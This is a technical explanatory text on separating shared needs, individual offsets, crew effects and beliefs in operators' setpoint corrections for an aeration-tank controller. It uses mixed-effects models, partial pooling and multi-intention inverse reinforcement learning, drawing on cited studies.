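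The late corrections make it unclear whether A approved of the settings before them. If the tank runs at 1.5 for three hours before A raises it to 2.0, a controller shouldn't count those three hours as approval of 1.5, because A may have been waiting to see whether the ammonia would come down by itself.

Even when an attentive operator leaves a setting uncorrected, their preferred value could lie anywhere in a range around it. Suppose A wants 2.0 but doesn't bother to correct gaps of up to 0.25. A would leave a proposed 1.8 alone. If the controller treats this as approval and gradually lowers the setting to save energy, it will end up at 1.75, the least air A will tolerate.

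Operators also miss proposals. Suppose A never corrects a good proposal and corrects 90% of the bad ones that A looks at. If A looks at every proposal, the lack of a correction favours a good proposal by odds of 10 to 1. If A looks at only 30% of them, the odds are about 1.4 to 1, so the lack of a correction is almost no evidence that the proposal was good. The control system could record whether A had the relevant screen open, as the researchers did by hand in the chemical workshop. If A never opened it, the controller should treat the missing correction as missing data.

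## How can an operator's personal offset be separated from what the whole plant wants?

Operator A adds 0.50 mg/L to the proposed oxygen setpoint on average, and operator B adds 0.10. A controller shouldn't adopt either number as is, even if neither operator acts out of habit, because each combines what the tank needs, what the operator prefers and what happened on that operator's shifts. A mixed-effects model, also called a hierarchical or multilevel model, estimates these parts together from all the operators' corrections.

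### The parts of a correction

For a correction log, the model is:

correction = shared offset + effect of plant state + operator offset + crew effect + effect of time since handover + shift effect + noise

Suppose A raises the setpoint by 0.75 mg/L half an hour after taking over, on a day when the incoming sewage contains 1 mg/L more ammonia than usual. The parts might be:

| Part | Size (mg/L) | When it comes back |
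|---|---|---|
| Shared offset | +0.30 | On every shift, whoever is on duty |
| Plant state | +0.10 | Whenever the incoming ammonia is this high |
| Operator offset | +0.20 | Whenever A is on duty |
| Crew effect | −0.05 | Whenever A's crew is on duty |
| Time since handover | +0.10 | Early in any shift |
| Shift effect | +0.05 | For the rest of this shift only |
| Noise | +0.05 | Never |

Only the shared offset and the effect of the plant state, 0.40 in total, belong in a proposal for every operator. The crew effect covers whatever a crew's members have in common, such as a supervisor who likes plenty of air. The shift effect covers anything unusual that lasted one shift and nobody recorded.

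The analyst estimates the shared offset and the effect of ammonia as ordinary regression coefficients. For operators, crews and shifts, the analyst assumes that individual effects come from bell curves centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve. An operator's personal baseline is then called a random intercept. "Random" means that the analyst treats operator A as one of many people who could have had the job, not that A behaves randomly.

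The effect of time since handover may need separate curves for day and night shifts. The meta-analysis *Work schedule characteristics and sleepiness* found that sleepiness increases during night shifts until about the seventh hour but doesn't increase during day shifts. If sleepy operators correct differently, a single curve would be wrong for both.

### Partial pooling and D's four corrections

Operator D's four corrections average +0.45, but they all come from one shift. The analyst could use 0.45 as D's offset (no pooling) or ignore who D is and use the shared offset (full pooling). Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, explains that both are extreme cases of the same model. No pooling assumes that the bell curve of operator offsets is infinitely wide, and full pooling assumes that it has no width.

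Partial pooling uses the width that the data suggest. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, give the formula for the simplest case, which we can write as:

estimate = w × operator's own average + (1 − w) × shared offset, where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation between operators, σ is the standard deviation of one operator's corrections, and n is the number of corrections. The weight w is close to 1 for an operator with many corrections and close to 0 for one with very few.

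The four operators' averages have a mean of 0.30, which serves as the shared offset for now, and a spread of about 0.20. Each operator's own corrections also have a spread of 0.20 around that operator's average. If D's four corrections are independent, the weight on D's own average, w, is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8, and D's estimate moves from 0.45 to 0.42.

They probably aren't independent, because a strong load on that shift would have raised all four. Suppose that half of the variance in an operator's corrections comes from differences between shifts, so that two corrections in the same shift have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of 0.04 then splits into 0.02 for the shift and 0.02 for noise. Averaging four corrections divides the noise by four but does nothing to the shift effect, so the average has a variance of 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.025. It would take 0.04 ÷ 0.025 = 1.6 independent corrections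 to get the same precision. In general:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation within a shift. With 1.6 effective corrections, w falls to 0.62 and D's estimate to 0.39.

| Operator | Raw average | Estimate if corrections are independent | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 | Estimate if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 8 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.11 | 8 | 0.12 |
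| C | 0.15 | 0.16 | 8 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 0.39 |

However many corrections D makes on that one shift, their effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2. Forty-four corrections on one shift count as 1.96, so one correction on each of two shifts would give the analyst slightly more information. The analyst has to estimate the correlation, ρ, from the other operators' logs, because a single shift can't show how much D varies between shifts.

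A change from 0.45 to 0.39 mg/L hardly matters for the tank. The uncertainty matters more. Even if the shared offset and both spreads are exactly right, the 95% range for D's offset runs from about 0.15 to 0.64 mg/L above the proposal, so D could be as cautious as A or much like C.

Partial pooling also helps an analyst compare many operators. Gelman and colleagues simulated eight schools whose true effects differed only slightly. With separate estimates, 7% of the pairwise comparisons were statistically significant, and 37% of those had the wrong direction. With partial pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 11% of those had the wrong direction. So an analyst who ranks eight operators by their raw averages may well put some of them in the wrong order. Bushnell and Wolfram gave each power plant operator a separate coefficient, so the gap between their best and worst operators probably includes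 some noise.

Pooling can make an estimate worse, though. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) finds that pooling is most likely to help when a group's own estimate is noisy and the common centre suits that group. D's estimate is noisy, but 0.30 may not suit D, because two of the operators average about 0.5 and the other two about 0.1. If A and D learned the job at another plant, pulling D's estimate towards A's would make more sense. Gelman and colleagues note that a model can do this by including a predictor such as where each person trained. But with only four operators, this split could easily be chance.

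### Why more corrections don't help much

The calculation so far treated the shared offset of 0.30 as known, but it is an average over four people, and four others might have given a different one.

The average for A, B or C can differ from the true shared offset because that operator is unusual (variance 0.04) or because of their particular shifts and noise (variance 0.04 ÷ 8 = 0.005). For D, the variance from shifts and noise is 0.025. The variances for all four operators add up to 0.20, so the standard error of their mean is √0.20 ÷ 4, or about 0.11. Treating all 64 corrections as independent draws would give 0.20 ÷ √64 = 0.025, less than a quarter of that.

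Collecting more corrections from the same four people could not reduce the standard error below 0.20 ÷ √4 = 0.10. Sixteen operators, each with as much data as A, would reduce it to about 0.05.

Even 0.11 is optimistic, because it assumes the analyst knows the spread between operators. If the spread is estimated from the four averages, a standard confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.62. All four operators raise the setpoint, but the interval just includes zero, so the average correction among operators in general could still be zero.

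This interval is for the average correction across all operators the plant might employ. If the plant only wants the average for its current four operators, the differences between them no longer add error, and the standard error falls to 0.05. That narrower average makes sense for next month's proposals, but not for a rule that will outlast the current staff.

The spread between operators is harder still to pin down. *A Flat Connection* (2026) points out that it depends on the number of groups, not on the amount of data per group. Four averages with a spread of 0.20 are compatible with a true spread anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.76, and the assumed spread affects how far each estimate moves:

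| Assumed spread between operators | Estimate for A | Estimate for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The same paper suggests refitting the model with a different assumption about the spread and checking which estimates change. In the aeration log, the assumed bell curve supplies 38% of the information about D but only 11% of the information about A, so there is more reason to doubt the estimate of D.

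Software often estimates a spread of exactly zero. In *Fixed or random?*, Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022) simulated plants growing on two to eight mountains that differed from one another. With few mountains, the fitted model often put the variance between them at zero. A controller with this result would give A and B the same setpoint and treat everything personal about their corrections as noise. Oberpriller and colleagues recommend switching to separate estimates for each group when the estimated variance is zero.

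Gomes quotes several guides that set a minimum of five groups for estimating the spread between them. In *Staffing of Regular, Cyclic 24/7 Operations*, a white paper for the US pipeline regulator, Miller (2011) recommends employing at least five controllers for a single desk with four crews. A desk with five controllers would therefore only just meet the guides' minimum, with each controller counted as a group. A company with several plants could estimate the spread from all of their operators together, if the plants are similar enough that a cautious operator at one would count as cautious at another.

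### Operators who respond differently to the same reading

The model above assumes that every operator adds 0.10 for each extra 1 mg/L of incoming ammonia. Suppose instead that A adds 0.30, while B removes 0.10 to keep the blowers from reaching full speed. The average response is still 0.10, but neither operator responds that way.

A random slope gives each operator a personal response to ammonia as well as a personal baseline. Without it, if A works most of the high-ammonia shifts, A's strong response to ammonia would be modelled as a large fixed offset. The controller would then wrongly predict the same extra air from A on low-ammonia shifts.

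An average slope can mislead by hiding opposite trends in different production runs. Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues (2026), in *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain*, studied 260 silicon wafers from 13 runs to predict the gain of a light-sensitive transistor, meaning how strongly it amplifies a current. A single slope for all runs was highly significant and suggested that gain fell by 3.68 units with each later position in the run, or about 90 units over 25 wafers. But when the runs were analysed separately, gain rose steeply with position in one (a rank correlation of +0.89) and fell steeply in three others (−0.72 to −0.83). The remaining runs showed no clear trend after a correction for multiple tests.

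Amirabgir and colleagues say that two independent methods, the separate correlations and the model's random slopes, confirm the change of sign. Both methods use the same wafers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with separate data. The evidence for a rising trend comes mainly from one run, although a correlation of 0.89 over 23 wafers is unlikely to be due to chance. The study includes no operators, but a controller that fits one ammonia slope to A and B would make the same kind of mistake.

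Overlooking such differences also makes analysts too confident. In one simulation by Oberpriller and colleagues, temperature affected plant height differently on each mountain but had no effect on average. A model with no terms for mountain gave a significant average effect in about 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%, and in about 80% when the mountains differed more. Gomes reached a more reassuring conclusion about models with few groups, but every group in those simulations had the same slope. If operators seem to respond differently to ammonia, the analyst should include random slopes, even though four operators are too few to show precisely how much the slopes vary.

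A steeper slope for A may mean that A cares more about ammonia than B does, or that B cares just as much but has less confidence in the blowers.

### What the rota must provide

In the ideal design, every operator faces the same conditions. *Universal inference for variance components* (2025) uses a textbook dataset in which every operator measured the electrical resistance of every resistor twice, so differences between operators can't be explained by which resistors they measured. About 55% of the variability came from the operators, and the estimated variance between resistors was zero.

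Two operators can't both run the tank on the same night, so a plant has to rely on overlap. Labour economists have a similar problem when they ask whether a firm pays well or just employs people who would earn a lot anywhere. Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026) explain the standard method in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*. It adds a worker effect to a firm effect and uses people who change firms to separate them. If nobody ever joins or leaves a firm, its effect can't be separated from those of its workers.

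In a control room, operators correspond to workers and crews to firms. Suppose operators who move from crew 1 to crew 3 reduce their corrections by 0.15 on average, and those who move from crew 2 to crew 3 reduce theirs by 0.05. Crew 1's effect on corrections must then be 0.10 higher than crew 2's, even if nobody has worked in both. A chain of such moves must connect all the crews the analyst wants to compare.

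Absences create many of these moves. Miller describes covering an empty slot by moving a shift worker over from another crew or bringing in a day worker. Miller also notes that a crew may consist of one person. In that case the crew is just a schedule, and the schedule's effect can be separated from the operator's only by using shifts where operators cover for each other.

Operators' moves between crews must also be unrelated to whatever the model leaves out. It's fine if cautious operators tend to join cautious crews, because the model includes both effects. But if the plant called A in whenever the forecast was bad and the log contained no weather data, A's extra air on those shifts would look like A's personal preference or an effect of the crew that A joined.

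Bonhomme and colleagues add that when only a few people have moved between two firms, the estimates are noisy, and the noise makes firms seem to differ more than they do. Likewise, if the only link between two crews in a plant is cover for a single sick day, the estimates would tend to exaggerate the differences between crews.

### Crews that always work under the same conditions

Suppose one fixed crew works all the night shifts, and its corrections are 0.30 mg/L higher than the day crews'. As with A's day shifts and B's night shifts, you can't tell from the log whether the hours or the people explain the difference.

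An ordinary regression with separate coefficients for the crew and for the night can't produce a unique answer here, which at least alerts the analyst. A mixed-effects model will usually produce one anyway. *Mixed-Effects Methods for Search and Matching Research* (2023) presents it as an advantage that the method can work with data where moves don't connect every group, at the price of pulling all the effects towards the average. For the night crew, the assumptions then determine the answer:

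| Assumption | Attributed to the night | Attributed to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day and crew vary equally | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Time of day has twice the spread of crew | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Night is an ordinary coefficient, crew a random effect | 0.30 | 0 |

These numbers look like findings, but the data support only their sum.

The same thing happens if one type of sewage arrives only when one crew is on duty. Say a brewery discharges its waste only at weekends, when the same crew always works. Measuring the strength of the sewage won't fully separate the brewery's effect from the crew's if the waste differs in some other way that matters. The analyst needs a weekend when another crew covers, or a weekday when the brewery discharges. A mine would have the same problem if one kind of ore arrived only during one crew's shifts.

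Each operator also has to work both early and late in the shift. If a rota always has B start the shift and C finish it, only B's offset includes the burst of activity after the handover.

All of this assumes that the labels in the log are right. In the transistor study, one batch number covered 45 wafers, about twice the usual number. Position and gain had a weak positive correlation of 0.25 across the whole batch, but when Amirabgir and colleagues restarted the count at the 26th wafer, the correlation became −0.47. They concluded that the batch was two runs. Similarly, if two operators share a login, their combined record could hide opposite habits.

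### Measurements that already contain the operator

Matching shifts on conditions that operators can't influence is harder when the plant's measurements partly reflect what the operators did. Jämsä-Jounela, Laine and Ruokonen ran into this problem at the Hitura nickel mine in Finland (*Ore Type based Expert Systems in Mineral Processing Plants*, 1998). Different ores there needed different treatment, but the type being processed was often unknown. The researchers wanted to identify the type from measurements such as the mills' power use, the feed rate, sulphuric acid consumption and readings from an X-ray analyser.

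Some of these measurements reflect the operator as well as the ore. For example, ore rich in the mineral serpentine uses up more acid, but an operator who adds acid generously could make any ore look richer in serpentine. The researchers combined the raw measurements into five new variables, mainly to remove the operators' influence. One was the ratio of the copper signal to the iron signal, and others estimated how easy the ore was to grind and how much nickel it contained. The plant's staff said the finished system could roughly identify the ore type. The paper doesn't measure how much of the operators' influence remained.

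In the aeration tank, the ammonia in the incoming sewage is likewise a much better measure of load than the ammonia in the tank. Suppose A's extra air lowers the tank's ammonia by 1 mg/L. A model that adjusts for the tank's ammonia then predicts that A will add 0.10 less than usual. When A adds 0.50 anyway, the model estimates A's personal offset as 0.30, although A adds only 0.20 more than the shared offset under the same load.

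Jämsä-Jounela and colleagues classified 1,232 shifts at a second Finnish mine, Kemi, by how the operators had set the cones that separate chromite from waste rock. The operators mostly kept the settings for the early stages constant and adjusted the final cleaning stage. Occasionally they treated one type of ore with settings that reduced profits. The classification didn't include who was on duty, so it can't show whether this was one operator's preference or something everyone did. To separate the two, a mixed-effects model would need the ore type and operator for each shift, and data from several operators who had processed that ore.

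### Checking the estimates

One useful check is to leave out each operator in turn, estimate the shared offset from the others and see how well it predicts the missing person:

| Operator left out | Average of the other three | That operator's own average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The estimate is always positive, so no single operator accounts for the shared offset. But for B and C it is less accurate than assuming no correction, which would have been off by only 0.10 and 0.15. Adding 0.30 to every proposal would suit A and D better and B worse, while C would still be 0.15 away from the proposal.

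The analyst should also test the model on shifts it hasn't seen, leaving out whole shifts instead of single corrections. If three of D's corrections stay in the data, the model can use them to detect that the shift was unusual, which makes the fourth easy to predict. With the spreads used here, and averages that the analyst knows exactly, the typical error would be 0.16 mg/L for one more correction from a familiar shift, 0.20 for a new shift and 0.28 for a new operator. Removing corrections at random measures only the first of these errors, but the controller will be used on new shifts and with new operators.

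The drop can be much larger in real data. One model that Amirabgir and colleagues tried explained about 50% of the variance in gain when they held out random wafers. When they held out whole runs, it did worse on average than guessing each run's own mean. That is a strict baseline, since nobody knows a new run's mean in advance. But even on a more lenient measure, which scored all the held-out wafers together, a simpler model explained only about 11%.

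Leaving out whole groups also matters when estimating variance. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) corrects variance estimates for noise by leaving out part of the data at a time. The estimated variance between firms was 0.0296 when the method left out one year of one worker's data, but 0.0241 when it left out the worker's whole history. The paper also uses a sample in which every firm stays connected to the others if any one worker is removed. A plant could apply the same standard to its rota, because if removing one operator disconnects two crews, the comparison between them depends entirely on that operator.

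When the crews stay connected, Bonhomme and colleagues recommend deleting some of the movers at random and repeating the analysis. If the estimated differences between crews grow with fewer movers, the estimates from the full data are probably too large as well.

### A shared offset can be a shared habit

An offset can pass all these checks without reflecting anything the plant needs. Suppose the same trainer taught all the operators to add 0.30 mg/L because an earlier controller kept the tank's oxygen too low. The model would assign this habit to the shared offset, just as it would a real need for oxygen. Rearranging the rota wouldn't separate the two, because every operator would bring the same habit to every shift. A faulty oxygen probe that every operator knew about would also produce a shared offset.

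If a new operator who trained elsewhere adds about 0.30 during their first few shifts, before anyone has told them to, the routine probably isn't just something the trainer passed on. A plant that trains all its own operators can't make this comparison. It would have to change the proposal or remove the need for the extra air, as in the tests for individual habits, and see whether the whole group responds.

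## Can operators' objectives be compared, and not only their setpoints?

A mixed-effects model estimates an offset in mg/L for each operator, but the offset doesn't show what the operator is trying to achieve. Operators can have the same aim and choose different setpoints, or vice versa.

In the earlier examples, the ideal oxygen setting is 2.0 mg/L for the ammonia objective and 1.0 mg/L for the energy objective. An operator who gives ammonia a weight of w and energy a weight of 1 − w has an ideal oxygen level of 1 + w mg/L. Operator B's usual setpoint of 1.60 mg/L corresponds to a weight of 0.6 on ammonia.

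Suppose three more operators, E, F and G, all enter 1.90. E gives ammonia a weight of 0.9. F gives ammonia the same weight as B does but believes the oxygen sensor reads 0.3 too high, so F enters 1.90 to get 1.60. G also uses B's weight but expects a storm, which would raise the best level for ammonia from 2.0 to 2.5, so G enters 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.90.

F and G therefore share B's objective, although their setpoints match E's exactly.

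### Telling a weight from a belief

The three operators would respond differently if something changed:

| Operator | After a technician shows that the sensor is accurate | When the forecast is dry | When energy costs count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (higher weight on ammonia) | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| F (distrusts the sensor) | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.73 |
| G (expects a storm) | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.64 |

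The last column assumes that operators know about the higher cost and respond to it fully. Even then, E and F would differ by only 0.09. With a standard deviation of 0.20 per correction, it would take about 20 independent corrections to separate the two predictions by two standard errors. The sensor check needs about two, so testing a suspected belief directly is much more efficient than waiting to infer it from how operators respond to prices.

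The plant could also ask operators to write down their estimates of the true oxygen level and the chance of a storm before they choose a setting. In a simulator, it could give everyone the same facts, so that the remaining differences would come from weights or skill.

F may be right about the sensor, in which case the controller should correct the reading on every shift. G may also be right about the storm.

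Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective that would explain someone's behaviour. Most methods for doing this assume that people correctly understand how their actions affect the world, as *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) points out. In that study, when people misunderstood those effects, a standard method learned the wrong objectives. It learned accurate ones after the researchers estimated people's beliefs and included them in the model.

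Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimated the objective and the system's behaviour together. This helps when the analyst doesn't know how the tank responds to air, but not with F, because F's mistake, if it is one, doesn't come from how the tank actually responds.

Beliefs and weights can also change together. *Identifying and Modeling Dynamic Preference Evolution in Multipurpose Water Resources Systems* argues that reservoir operators' preferences shift towards whichever objective has recently done badly. An operator who adds air after an ammonia breach would fit this description, but may simply now think another breach is more likely.

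### Shared weights plus a personal deviation

In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) proposed a way to learn from several experts who do the same task with different preferences. They treat each expert's objective as a draw from a population of objectives and estimate the population and the individual objectives together. The estimate for an expert with little data can then use information from the others, as in partial pooling, but the model pools objectives instead of setpoints.

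Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use a version that suits a correction log well. Operator i's weights are θ + εᵢ, where θ is the list of shared weights and εᵢ is a personal deviation. Each operator also has a separate confidence parameter, βᵢ. For a single choice of setpoint, the likelihood of the whole log is:

P(log | θ, ε, β) = ∏ᵢ ∏ₜ exp[βᵢ(θ + εᵢ)·f(aᵢₜ)] ÷ Σₐ exp[βᵢ(θ + εᵢ)·f(a)]

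Here aᵢₜ is the setting operator i chose in correction t, and f(a) lists how well setting a serves each aim, for example as minus its squared distance from 2.0 and from 1.0. The product ∏ runs over all operators and all their corrections. If a choice has lasting effects, f also has to include its later consequences.

Operators' beliefs belong in f. If the controller calculates f for every operator from its own assumptions about the sensor, F's distrust of the sensor can only show up in εᵢ, where it will look like a stronger concern about ammonia.

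The likelihood depends only on the sum θ + εᵢ, so it can't determine θ. Suppose three operators have weights on ammonia of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The shared weight could be 0.7 with deviations of −0.1, −0.1 and +0.2, or it could be zero with deviations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Both fit the log equally well. A prior has to settle it:

εᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²) and βᵢ ~ Gamma

The first part makes large deviations unlikely, and τ is the typical size of a deviation. Beliaev and Pedarsani get a similar effect by adding a penalty on large deviations. The second part keeps βᵢ positive and makes extreme values unlikely. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a gamma distribution for this too. The weights must also add up to one, because the choices determine only the product of β and the weights.

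The algorithm learns by comparing each operator's log with the model's predictions:

change in θ ∝ Σᵢ βᵢ(observedᵢ − predictedᵢ)

change in εᵢ ∝ βᵢ(observedᵢ − predictedᵢ) − pull towards zero

"Observed" is the average of f over the settings the operator chose, and "predicted" is the average that the current weights imply. If E protects against ammonia more than the model predicts, the algorithm raises both the shared weight on ammonia and E's deviation. Data from operators who protect less than predicted lower the shared weight. With a bell-curve prior, the deviations add up to zero at the best fit, so the shared weights are the plain average of the operators' estimated weights, which is 0.7 in the example.

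This average depends partly on the analyst's choice of prior. A prior that penalises the absolute size of each deviation, rather than its square, would give the median, 0.6, and treat the third operator as an exception. We can't tell from the log which prior is right. Neither would give 0.9, even if the third operator is the only one who has understood the risk.

The weights add information beyond the setpoints only when the load or prices change. If neither changed, each weight would just be the setpoint minus one. B and E normally differ by 0.30 mg/L, and a model of fixed offsets predicts that they always will. The weights predict a difference of 0.39 mg/L when energy costs count double, because B cares more about energy and so cuts the air more. A plant can check which prediction is more accurate.

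Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested their population model in simulations, but not on people. They sampled up to 20 related tasks from a population and gave the model one 50-step demonstration of each. It did better than a version that assumed one common objective, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues also combine shared weights with more than one β, but for a different reason. They use separate values for the demonstrations a person gives at first and those the robot requests later, because people pay attention to different things in each. A plant that adds simulator runs to its correction log should likewise use separate β values for the runs and the logged corrections.

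### A few distinct objectives

Operators might instead fall into a few groups, with one objective per group. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) describes an algorithm that finds such groups without knowing who produced which record. The algorithm starts with random weights for each group. It calculates the probability that each record came from each group, then re-estimates each group's weights from all the records, counting each record in proportion to its probability of coming from that group. It repeats these two steps several times.

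The test used a simulated highway, where one person drove in four styles, including a safe one and one that hit every car. Learning from the groups worked much better than pooling all the data or using only the latest drive. However, four exaggerated driving styles are much easier to tell apart than four operators who differ by 0.3 mg/L.

The analyst has to choose the number of groups in advance. Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* removes this requirement with a Dirichlet process prior. Under this prior, a new record joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant, α. If ten shifts have split into groups of seven and three, and α is 1, the next shift initially has a 64% chance of joining the larger group, a 27% chance of joining the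 smaller one and a 9% chance of starting a new one. The method then updates these probabilities using the choices made on that shift.

In a simulated highway task with three types of driver, the method found 3.1 to 3.3 groups on average. The policies it learned earned about 0.35 units less reward than the best possible policies. The shortfall was 0.52 when every record was analysed separately. With the older algorithm, it was 0.89 when up to six groups were allowed and 4.53 when the limit was three, the correct number. Under the limit of three, the older algorithm found only 2.2 groups on average, so it must sometimes have merged different types of driver. All the drivers shared one confidence parameter, which would be a problem in a control room, where an erratic operator might look like someone with a different objective.

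Grouping operators also overstates confidence if it treats corrections from the same shift as independent. Suppose there are two groups, with ideals of 1.6 and 2.0, and operator D's four corrections average 1.95. If the corrections are independent, the odds that D belongs to the higher group are about 400 to 1. If they have the within-shift correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the odds are only 11 to 1.

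Recent work keeps the same basic idea. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, perfectly sorted records from two simulated types, scoring 1 on an index of agreement on which a method that pools everyone scores 0. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) lets the objective change from one step to the next, depending on the recorded context. This would suit an operator who saves energy until the load rises and then considers only ammonia.

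*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) reverses the usual order by first grouping records with similar behaviour and then learning one objective per group. The method doesn't need the number of groups to be set in advance, and it beat an earlier neural network method in the paper's tests. But it would be risky to use on E, F and G, the three operators who enter 1.90. They behave the same way on an ordinary day, so the method would put them in one group with one objective. It would put B in another group, even though B has the same objective as F and G.

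Groups in a plant log may reflect operating conditions rather than different people. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a hidden variable to sort control data from a stirred reactor and a bioreactor. Their groups were operating modes, such as different feed compositions or setpoints. An analyst who finds two groups in a correction log should therefore check whether they correspond to different operators or different operating modes.

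### One objective and different levels of skill

Other methods assume that everyone wants the same thing but that some people are better at it. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each person an expertise level, ρ, between 0 and 1. When there are four settings to choose from, the model is:

P(setting) = ρ × P\*(setting) + (1 − ρ) ÷ 4

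All the experts share P\*, the best way of choosing. A person with expertise ρ = 1 follows P\* exactly, and a person with ρ = 0 chooses at random. The algorithm learns P\* and each person's expertise together, with no prior information about who is good at choosing.

This method works well when people share the same goal. In chess endgames, the estimated expertise of five groups of players rose in the same order as their ratings, although only from 0.921 to 0.933. The method was also tested on a task where a robot arm puts a nut on a rod, using demonstrations from six people of varying skill. It succeeded 66% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the best alternative that ignored who gave each demonstration.

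Suppose three operators of the aeration tank each enter 1.5 nine times and 2.0 once. A fourth enters 2.0 nine times and 1.5 once, because only this operator has noticed that solids settle at 1.5. The fourth log is as consistent as the others. But the best-fitting version of the model assigns the three an expertise of 1 and the fourth an expertise of 0, the same as for someone who picks settings at random, so the controller would give no weight to the fourth operator's entries.

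Beliaev and colleagues also let expertise depend on the situation, which could make this worse. An operator who differs from other operators only when the mixer is off would count as skilled in normal operation and unskilled with the mixer off, when their knowledge matters most.

The later model by Beliaev and Pedarsani allows consistent deviations as well as random ones, so it would distinguish the fourth operator from a careless one. However, it treats the deviation as a mistake about the true objective, and the controller follows only the shared weights. The shared weights, averaged over the four operators, give a setpoint of about 1.65, so the fourth operator's concern would raise the setpoint by only 0.10 from the other three's average of 1.55.

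In their grid-world tests, the policy it learned did 30% better on average than one from a standard method that treated all the demonstrators as a single expert. But the simulated demonstrators' errors were random and centred on zero, so averaging would tend to cancel them, which it wouldn't do for errors that three operators learned from the same trainer. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they can't guarantee the method recovers the true objective.

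In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the analyst declares how far each person might be from the best behaviour instead of estimating skill from the log. The method then keeps every objective compatible with all the declarations. Kim and colleagues prove that a model with a separate β for each person, set from the same declarations, can keep a fixed error even when the data almost reveal the best behaviour. Their method avoids this problem if the declarations are true.

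For example, if B at 1.60 and E at 1.90 are each within 0.3 mg/L of the ideal, the weight on ammonia must be between 0.6 and 0.9. If each is within 0.1, no weight fits both. That result would be a useful warning that the declarations are wrong or that B and E don't share an objective. But if a manager declares that E could be off by 0.5 and B by only 0.1, the range becomes 0.5 to 0.7, which excludes E's actual weight of 0.9. The method still assumes one common objective, so the manager's declaration has ruled out E's objective before the analysis starts.

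### Evidence from industrial data

The closest industrial study looked at production planners rather than control room operators. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) analysed 70 production plans from a Dow plant that makes eight products. They listed seven possible aims, such as low storage costs and few production gaps, and calculated the weights on those aims under which the plans came closest to optimal.

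The weight on storage costs came out as zero. An expert planner confirmed that planners never calculate these costs and instead keep stocks within target ranges. The planner also agreed that running short is worse than having too much, but rejected two of the interpretations. One was that planners balance production gaps against stock levels; they almost never stop the plant on purpose. Dixit and colleagues suggest that the few gaps in the plans had outside causes that their model didn't include. Fitting the model to those gaps made them look more acceptable than they were. An operator's unrecorded phone call could distort a weight in the same way.

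Dixit and colleagues assumed that the several planners who made these plans all had the same objective, so the weights can't show whether their objectives differed. Only one planner commented on the results, and an interpretation that planner rejected could have been right for another.

*Integrating Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Direct Policy Search* similarly inferred a single trade-off between flood control and water supply from the historical operation of Lake Como in Italy. The learned policy closely reproduced that operation, but it too describes the system as a whole.

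Comparing individual operators is also technically difficult. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most methods for multiple objectives handle only discrete situations and don't extend to large, continuous ones. To use them, a plant would first have to reduce its thousands of signals to a few categories, and it might lose the signal that explains a correction.

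### Mistakes that look like preferences

A model with separate objectives for each operator can make the opposite error and treat a misreading as a preference. In Beishon's paper-machine study, one of three operators read a gauge differently from the other two. If the model has separate weights for each operator and is built on the assumption that all three read the gauge correctly, that operator appears to have different objectives. A controller designed to follow those objectives would keep reproducing the misreading.

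The four logs with settings of 1.5 and 2.0 show how much depends on the assumption:

| Assumption | Conclusion about the fourth operator | Controller's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One objective, different skill | Unskilled | About 1.5 for everyone |
| A few distinct objectives | Belongs to a separate group | About 1.5 for three operators, about 2.0 for the fourth |
| A continuous spread of objectives | Cares more than average about ammonia | A personal value for each, with the fourth's a little below 2.0 |

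If the fourth operator has misread a gauge, everyone should get 1.5. If the solids do settle at 1.5, everyone should get 2.0, but none of the three models would give that result. The models can differ on the fourth operator, but none allows for one operator being right about the tank while the other three are wrong.

The fourth operator's consistency makes random carelessness unlikely, but a misread gauge would produce an equally steady log. To tell a misreading from a preference, the plant could ask the operator to read the gauge aloud and measure the solids at 1.5.

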